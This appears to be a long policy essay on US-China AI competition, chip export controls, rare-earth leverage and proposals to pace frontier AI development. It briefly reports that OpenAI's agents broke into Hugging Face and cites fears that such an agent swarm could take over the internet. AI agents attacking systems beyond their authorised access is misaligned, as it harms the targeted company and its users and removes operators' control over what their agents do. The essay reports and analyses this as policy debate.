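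The sales also showed that Beijing wanted the chips less than Chinese companies did. In the autumn of 2025, according to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*, China's cyberspace regulator once again told companies not to buy Nvidia chips. When Trump approved the H200, China reportedly planned to limit purchases and to exclude the chips from its domestic subsidies. This may have been a bargaining tactic, since China might have to concede more if it seemed desperate for the chips. But Beijing also wants its own chip industry to have customers. Companies such as DeepSeek want the chips, but the government would decide whether to sign a treaty. In the example, if the Chinese government valued relief at 7 instead of 10 because imports would hurt Huawei, then even today it would have to be 86 per cent sure that relief would last.

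The administration's interest in a trade deal also discouraged new controls. In the summer of 2025, Winter-Levy told a conference that he didn't know when the US would restrict more chipmaking equipment, because export controls might be up for negotiation in the trade talks (Export Compliance Daily, *US Seems Hesitant to Control Chip Equipment to Avoid Hurting China Talks*, 2025). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) had warned in May that using chips as leverage in a series of bilateral deals could give away valuable technology for "illusory trade concessions". It was writing mainly about sales to other countries, but the warning fits the H200 decision well. Once the US has relaxed a control in return for money or soybean purchases, it has less to offer China for an agreement on safety.

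### China's rare earths

China has leverage of its own. It dominates the supply of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for powerful magnets in cars, electronics and weapons. After Trump announced new tariffs in April 2025, Beijing restricted American access to rare-earth magnets and other products that the US could get only from China. On 9 October it announced further restrictions, which it said were a response to a new American export rule.

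Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, three weeks later and agreed to a truce. China suspended its October restrictions for a year. The US suspended its "50 per cent rule", which had extended export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones. Atlantic Council's *Dispatch from Beijing* describes a visit the following month, when Chinese officials involved in the talks were highly satisfied with the relationship. The visiting analyst thought rare earths had given China a "magic lever" that made it the equal of the US, and that the officials would be reluctant to give it up.

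This weakens the American offer, because China may be able to get chips without accepting any limits on AI. Suppose China thinks it has a 40 per cent chance of winning the same relief by threatening to withhold rare earths. In the bargaining example, the relief is worth 10 to China, so the threat is worth 4. A safety deal is also worth 4, because China loses 6 from the limits. China would then have no reason to prefer the deal, and any doubt about whether the relief would last would make the deal worse than the threat.

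Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, writes that China's rare-earth restrictions "spooked" Washington into a détente over technology, which may sacrifice long-term advantage for short-term stability. Rare earths also make McGuire's plan riskier than it appears in his essay, which doesn't mention them. If the US closed every gap in its chip controls, China would probably retaliate, and the US would need other rare-earth suppliers before it could hold out for long. China could make those suppliers unprofitable by flooding the market with cheap rare earths, as it has done before.

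The Busan truce shows that the two governments can trade relief from restrictions even while they distrust each other. Each side suspended restrictions it could quickly restore, and neither had to rely on the other's promise for more than a year. Chips are harder to trade this way because the US can stop future sales but can't take back the chips China has already bought.

### Are chips the right thing to bargain with?

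According to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), both the Biden and Trump administrations have treated advanced chips as a valuable asset to restrict or bargain with. The British think tank considers this outdated because smugglers evade the controls, developers can improve models without more computing power, and countries increasingly benefit from spreading AI through their economies, which often takes only small models.

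If chips matter less, relief from the controls is worth less to China. The smuggling argument supports this conclusion, since China has little reason to make concessions for permission to buy chips if it can already get them. The efficiency argument is weaker, because a better algorithm lets a company do more with each chip, which can make additional chips more valuable. Chatham House itself accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power.

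Chatham House's complaint about inconsistency matters more for a deal. Trump scrapped Biden's diffusion rule and relaxed controls on chips such as the H200, while Congress was working on the Chip Security Act, which would make companies verify that their chips stay in authorised places. Chatham House worries mainly about allies that can't plan around such changes, but China has the same difficulty. The US banned the H20 and allowed it again within about three months. A Chinese official who remembers that might well think there is less than a 60 per cent chance that relief from the controls would last.

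Chatham House would add other controls, including limits on the computing power available for training and checks on who uses advanced models through the cloud. These could also give the US more to trade. Cloud access is safer to offer than chips because the US can switch it off if China cheats, but China would value it less for the same reason.

CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* says that governments historically adjusted export controls only when an adversary's behaviour, the technology or the threat changed, and never used them as bargaining chips. By that standard, allowing H200 sales to China in return for a quarter of the revenue was improper, because the danger had not changed. Lifting a control after China had accepted limits that inspectors could verify would be easier to defend, since China's behaviour would have changed.

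Brookings published advice in July 2026 to keep export controls out of the AI talks and to limit the talks to a modest exchange of technical practices. McGuire also wants to keep the subjects apart, though he hopes to put more pressure on China. Keeping them apart stops an argument about chips from taking over a meeting about safety, as one did in Geneva. But it also means the US can't offer chips in return for safety commitments.

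### Do the controls poison trust?

The forum dispute between alesziegler and supporters of the controls began with the H200 decision. alesziegler thought selling the chips might help build the trust a joint pause needs. Wildeford replied that the controls were "already priced in" because China had lived with them since 2022. In Wildeford's view, the diplomatic damage was done, and lifting the controls would give away an advantage without winning back the trust.

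alesziegler answered that a deal needs both leverage and trust, and that the US already has plenty of leverage because of its global power. Trust is what the two countries lack. Ending a hostile policy may not restore all the trust it cost, but it is still better than continuing the policy. As a comparison, alesziegler pointed to the financial markets, which fell when Trump announced his tariffs in April 2025 and partly recovered when he partly reversed them.

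Events in 2025 give this argument little support. Chinese officials seem to have drawn confidence from rare earths and from Trump's friendliness towards Xi, not from American goodwill over the H20. If China's government thinks it forced a concession, it will conclude that force works. But the H20 sales were a poor test of the argument, because Trump offered them as business, not as a step towards cooperation on AI. Wildeford's argument is also limited, because even if China has got used to the old controls, a new one, such as the restriction on cloud access in November 2026, can do new damage.

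Erich Grunewald defended the controls on different grounds, using a set of plans by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. In Plan A, countries reach an international agreement. In Plan B, the US uses a secure lead to work on safety. In Plan C, a leading company has to do this without much government help. Grunewald thinks that B and C are much more likely than A, that the controls help in both, and that lifting the controls unilaterally would hardly change the chance of an agreement.

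alesziegler accepts that the controls help with Plan B but doesn't see how they help with Plan C, where it matters little whether the leading company is American or Chinese. The controls could give such a company more time to be careful, but only if its American competitors also waited.

Both sides can agree that a pause is unlikely and still disagree about the controls. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a joint pause without controls, and that a pause would be worth 50 points more than no pause. If the controls add 2 points to any outcome without a pause, they do more harm than good once they cut the chance of a pause below about 6 per cent. If they add 6 points, they are worth having even if they eliminate the chance of a pause. The dispute therefore depends on how much a longer American lead would improve safety, as well as on how much China resents the controls.

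In a later post, alesziegler argued that China won't accept a permanently inferior position in AI, partly because its government sees the century before 1949 as a time when stronger powers exploited a technologically backward China. A pause would then have to set the same ceiling for both countries, and the US would have to let China catch up. alesziegler suggested this may be why the superpowers signed nuclear arms treaties only after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up.

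The Cold War record is more mixed than either alesziegler or McGuire suggests. The US and the Soviet Union signed a hotline agreement and a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, while the US was still well ahead in missiles. They didn't agree to limit missiles until 1972, when they were roughly equal. McGuire says the talks achieved nothing of substance until the Cuban missile crisis, but the US had its lead before the crisis too. So the lead alone didn't produce an agreement, and fear of a shared disaster seems to have mattered more. Mythos had a similar but milder effect in 2026.

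alesziegler would have the US offer China an international framework first and impose controls only if China refused, in the way that sanctions on Russia are tied to its invasion of Ukraine. China would then know what it had to do to end them. The controls of 2022 came with no such offer, and China can't satisfy Jake Sullivan's aim of the largest possible lead by making its AI safer. Grunewald objected that only a president can try one plan and then the other. An advocate has to choose a position without knowing which plan the government will follow, and a control that would be useful in a negotiation may end up in the hands of officials who never intend to negotiate.

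## What could safety advocates have done instead?

The hawkish turn was a mistake only if people in AI safety had a better option. They had four serious alternatives. They could have argued for safety rules at home without bringing in China, or supported chip controls without describing AI as a race. They could have worked towards a halt that the US and China could both verify, or relied on deterrence to keep either country from trying to win.

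### Safety rules at home

A dangerous American model will probably harm Americans first, so a legislature can regulate AI companies for the reasons it regulates drug makers, whatever China does. Supporters of California's SB 1047 took this approach, as did Senator Hawley when he asked for product liability. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes the general case for regulation. He thinks a few unrestrained companies competing for customers and investors are likely to produce the worst outcomes, and that regulation can change their incentives. He agrees with Dario Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but he doesn't want the industry to police itself.

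The public would support such rules. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* reports that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, and that the share is almost as high among Republicans.

The strongest objection is that an American law wouldn't bind developers abroad. A senator will ask what happens if China builds the AI that American companies may not, so even an advocate who never mentions China needs an answer. Advocates of testing rules have a good one in Scott Alexander's estimate that such rules would shorten the US lead by a few days, but that estimate doesn't help anyone who wants a long delay.

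The Trump administration has held back American models despite its constant talk of winning. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, according to Fortune (2026). So the administration can accept weeks of delay when a particular model alarms officials. But it acted with few rules and little transparency, and in Anthropic's case it used export law, a tool that hawks favor.

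### Chip controls without the race

Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, comes closest to the second option. She believes AI is too powerful to let a rival take the lead, and she doesn't want China to reach parity. But she thinks Chinese leaders also hear the talk of a decisive victory, and that if they believed it, they would have to catch up at any cost or stop American AI altogether, perhaps by moving against Taiwan.

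She would concentrate on protecting model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, because she considers them the main American advantage. She would also give other countries access to the best models on secure hardware, so that they would have less reason to fear being left behind. A reader's letter in The Straits Times takes a similar position. Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, grants that the arguments for export controls may be sound, but thinks that leading with them gives up more political room than it gains in leverage.

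The obvious objection to softening the rhetoric is that Beijing minds the controls more than the hawkish language. In KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety could look like if the US also restricts China's access to computing power, a question that softer language wouldn't answer.

American rhetoric seems to matter to some of the people who build Chinese models. In September 2026 a DeepSeek researcher, Liu Shengyu, wrote that he was staying at the company partly because Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as bad as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* suggests that he saw the comparison as a fair reply to Amodei's accusations against the Chinese system, and reports that online comments on his post were overwhelmingly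 supportive. But Liu also wrote that he kept working because other companies would build the same thing if he stopped, and softer American rhetoric would not change that.

Werner concedes that alarm about China is "essentially the only effective contemporary strategy" for winning support from both parties. But she is talking about government money for AI, whereas a few officials wrote the 2022 chip controls under existing powers, without needing a vote in Congress. Jake Sullivan could have issued the same rules without announcing that America wanted as large a lead as possible, and advocates outside government could have defended them without calling AI a race. Of the four options, this one would have required giving up the least.

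### A halt that both sides can check

Max Tegmark's tool AI strategy would keep AGI off the market until its makers can show that they control it. His Future of Life Institute went further in 2025, calling for a ban on superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The AI Safety Newsletter reported that the call had over 50,000 signatories.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in AI safety, has drafted the treaty that such a prohibition would need. A coalition led by the US and China would:

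1. Limit how much computing power anyone may use to train a model.
2. Track AI chips and check what their owners do with them.
3. Ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect.

Under the treaty, people could keep using existing AI. Its drafters acknowledge that the world would forgo some useful technology, the US would give up its lead, and inspections could leak secrets. They also acknowledge that the treaty would create some openings for authoritarian abuse, though they think fewer than the present course does. They don't expect governments to adopt it soon, and they propose stages leading up to it.

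Rendall and colleagues argue that better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware eventually, so a treaty based on counting chips can only delay it. They also compare such plans to the 1940s proposals for international control of atomic energy, which faced many of the same obstacles. They have more hope for joint safety research, which could succeed even if governments never agree on limits.

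No advocate could have obtained this treaty in 2021. But methods for checking what a chip is doing take years to develop, and nobody needs China's permission to start. If advocates had put as much effort into verification as into chip controls, a president who wanted an agreement in 2026 would have had better methods for verifying compliance.

### Deterrence

The fourth option appeared in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety. It is a case against racing from people hawks would listen to, since Schmidt chaired the commission that called for controls on chipmaking equipment and Wang had told Congress that the United States must keep up with China. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, the three warn that officials might play "global Russian roulette" by accepting a double-digit risk of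 losing control of AI to avoid losing to a rival.

"Superintelligence Strategy", by Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, proposes an alternative called "mutual assured AI malfunction", modelled on nuclear deterrence. If one country made a bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would find out through spying and then sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and if necessary by bombing data centres. Every government would know this in advance, so the danger that a long lead might provoke an attack would deter them all from trying. The plan doesn't require governments to trust each other. The paper still calls for keeping advanced chips out of the wrong hands.

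The plan depends on the threat being believable. Suppose China thinks an American project has a 30 per cent chance of leaving it dominated, which it considers half as bad as nuclear war. Suppose also that attacking the project carries a 10 per cent risk of nuclear war. If nuclear war counts as a loss of 1, an attack that is sure to stop the project spares China an expected loss of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and adds an expected loss of 0.10. China then has reason to attack, and the Americans have reason to hold back. If the attack works only half the time, it spares China 0.075, which is less than the 0.10 it adds, so the Americans can ignore the threat.

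Peter Wildeford, who defended the chip controls as something to trade in a treaty, and Oscar Delaney replied to the plan in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described changes the plan would need to meet the conditions for deterrence. Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether cyberattacks would work. Fear of sabotage also gives each country a reason to hide and harden its data centres, which would make treaty inspections more difficult.

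### Would Washington have listened?

Defenders of the turn can accept that some of these options were better in theory but argue that none was available. Both parties had turned against China before AI safety advocates had any influence, and the legal tools already existed. An advocate who refused to talk about China would have been replaced in policy discussions by somebody who didn't care about losing control of AI. The chip controls would have gone ahead without the advocate's support, but perhaps also without the duty to report safety tests that Biden imposed in 2023.

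Amodei gives a similar account of his own choices in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, where he says transparency laws and chip controls had felt like all that was possible. He compares political institutions to Tolkien's walking tree Treebeard, who needs a whole day to say hello.

The critics begin their answer by pointing out that Washington's hawks wanted to hold back Huawei and Chinese chipmakers, but few officials had thought about AGI. According to The Cairo Review, once the worry about misuse of AI had narrowed to China, policy came to combine helping American companies pursue AGI with slowing China down. Safety advocates contributed part of that idea, so they can't say Washington already held it.

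If, as defenders object, Washington's course was already fixed, then advocates' support didn't change it either, and they can't take credit for the controls. They can take credit only for what else their access achieved, and most of that came from concern about AI itself.

The strength of the objection depends on how settled Washington was. Suppose a race policy had a 90 per cent chance of adoption without the advocates' help and 95 per cent with it, and that their access raised the chance of a useful safety law from 10 to 30 per cent. They then added 5 points to the chance of the bad outcome and 20 to the chance of the good one. Going along would have been right unless the race policy did more than four times as much harm as the law did good. If their help instead raised the chance of a race policy from 60 to 80 per cent, with the same effect on the safety law, going along would have been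 wrong if the policy did more harm than the law did good. The first set of numbers looks closer to the truth for controls on chipmaking equipment, and the second for the idea that America must reach AGI first.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies tested support for an alternative by publishing an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports. They left open when those tools should be used to slow development.

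More than 1,300 people soon signed the letter. They included Amodei, Ilya Sutskever and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, called it the most important open letter in years and said it increased his hope "that we will manage to not die".

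Sam Altman said on a podcast that companies "may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare for new capabilities. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma. IFP, the think tank whose chip projections Alexander used, later turned the letter's request into a recommendation that the US use its AI dialogue with China to draw up joint guidelines on rapid advances in AI and to prepare ways of verifying them.

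The letter is the best evidence that the third option, or at least its first step, had supporters among people whose support mattered. It doesn't show that the same people would have signed in 2022. They signed after AI agents had attacked a real company, and when their employers thought they might be close to automating AI research.

### What did Amodei ask for?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for AI capabilities to improve more slowly. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. Training would continue under his proposal, but companies would have time to align and safeguard their models, and outsiders would have time to confirm that they had.

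His plan has three steps, which governments and companies could take out of order:

1. Each leading company lets outside evaluators work inside it, with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help because it raises legal problems.
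3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the others comply.

The second step deals with a weakness in the older argument for staying ahead of China. A lead over China doesn't help Anthropic slow down if OpenAI carries on.

Amodei also explained why he hadn't asked for this earlier. He thinks a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His argument is reasonable for laboratory research but much weaker for treaties and inspection methods, which people could have worked on in 2023 without any models.

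Amodei's position on China changed much less. He wrote that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger for the United States and the world", KPBS reports. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. He wanted democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", a phrase that NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* traces to the Biden administration. Chhabra (2025), who helped design the chip controls and later joined Anthropic, had used nearly the same words to the Senate nine months earlier. But Amodei also wrote that pacing AI worldwide "will require cooperation with China".

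| | Amodei in 2024 and early 2025 | Amodei in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of AI in democracies | Scale quickly | Slow down enough for safety to keep up |
| Chips for China | Stronger export controls | No powerful chips, chipmaking equipment or remote access |
| Size of the lead | Military superiority | As large as possible |
| Purpose of the lead | To make rivals accept the coalition's terms | To let companies be careful, and to keep authoritarian states from being first |
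| Agreement with China | After China can no longer win | An attempt at coordination, with verification |

Amodei kept his positions on chips and on a democratic lead, but dropped the plan to win by scaling AI quickly, which was the part of the entente strategy that Tegmark objected to most. In a second essay on 30 November, he argued that tighter export controls would help the US stay ahead, which would give its companies room to develop their models more carefully, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Leopold Aschenbrenner made the same argument in 2024, but Amodei wants to start using the lead now.

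Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that America can't just stop while China continues, but finds a contradiction in the September essay. If AI becomes powerful enough to matter more than factories, energy and alliances, he asks, why assume that the US will still control it? The fear of losing to China and the fear of losing control of AI can be consistent if having a lead makes developers more cautious. Bauschard's question is harder to answer for anyone who wants the largest possible lead, because a company pursuing that goal would never give up some of its lead to be careful.

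### How did Trump and Beijing respond?

Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all supported the essay, and that Altman promised OpenAI would also let in outside evaluators. Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, who had written a month earlier of the need to "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

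Trump called the demands for a slowdown part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake America. NDTV points out that he and Amodei agreed that China needed to be kept from catching up. Leavy (2026) took Trump's side in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

This was a good test of the realist objection because Amodei had used the full hawkish framing. He had warned of a Chinese lead, asked for tighter controls and promised that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice America's advantage. Trump took the warning as a reason to refuse the slowdown. He would surely have refused it after a gentler essay too, so the framing may have done no harm with him, but it didn't bring the benefit its defenders claim.

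The framing did provoke hostility in Beijing. A Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the governance of AI, and that all parties should work together. State newspapers were hostile too, but China Daily ended its attack by calling for cooperation on risks that neither country can manage alone, and mentioned the planned talks as an opportunity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. Guo did not offer to slow down, and nobody can tell whether China would have made that offer to an American who didn't bring up chips.

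The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged both governments to discuss pacing at their September talks, which produced plans for an incident channel. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) wants the US to threaten China's trade to get a mutual deal. He thinks China will never accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. If he is right, Amodei's first aim gets in the way of his third step. Anthropic had argued earlier in the year that a lead of 12 to 24 months would make safety talks with China easier.

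### What could Congress pass now?

In his November essay Amodei proposed five principles for a law. Companies would have to assess the risks of training a model, using it internally and releasing it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the most advanced models. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, and a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve its successors. The government could block a model whose safeguards were too weak for its abilities. None of these rules depends on a theory about China, so Amodei had largely adopted the first option while keeping the hawkish one.

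Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no safety incident caused the delay. If so, this is the kind of planned slowdown that defenders of a lead had promised. If the whole delay comes out of the lead, six weeks would use up about a fifth of the seven months that Epoch AI measured. However, Anthropic itself will wait 14 days before using a new model for AI research, far less time than Amodei wants the law to require.

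*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. People who want a halt were unimpressed for the opposite reason: Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026) quotes Congressman Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence, replying that laws are better than blog posts.

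The November elections improved the chances of a law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress and that, in an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. But Trump can veto a bill, and by the roundup's figures an override would need the votes of at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans.

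Tighter chip controls would be easier to pass. The scandal over Jensen Huang's ties to a suspected Chinese agent had already pushed both parties towards them, and Wiblin expects majorities in both would vote to restore and strengthen them. He supports this because he thinks it would put the US in a stronger position if it ever wants a treaty.
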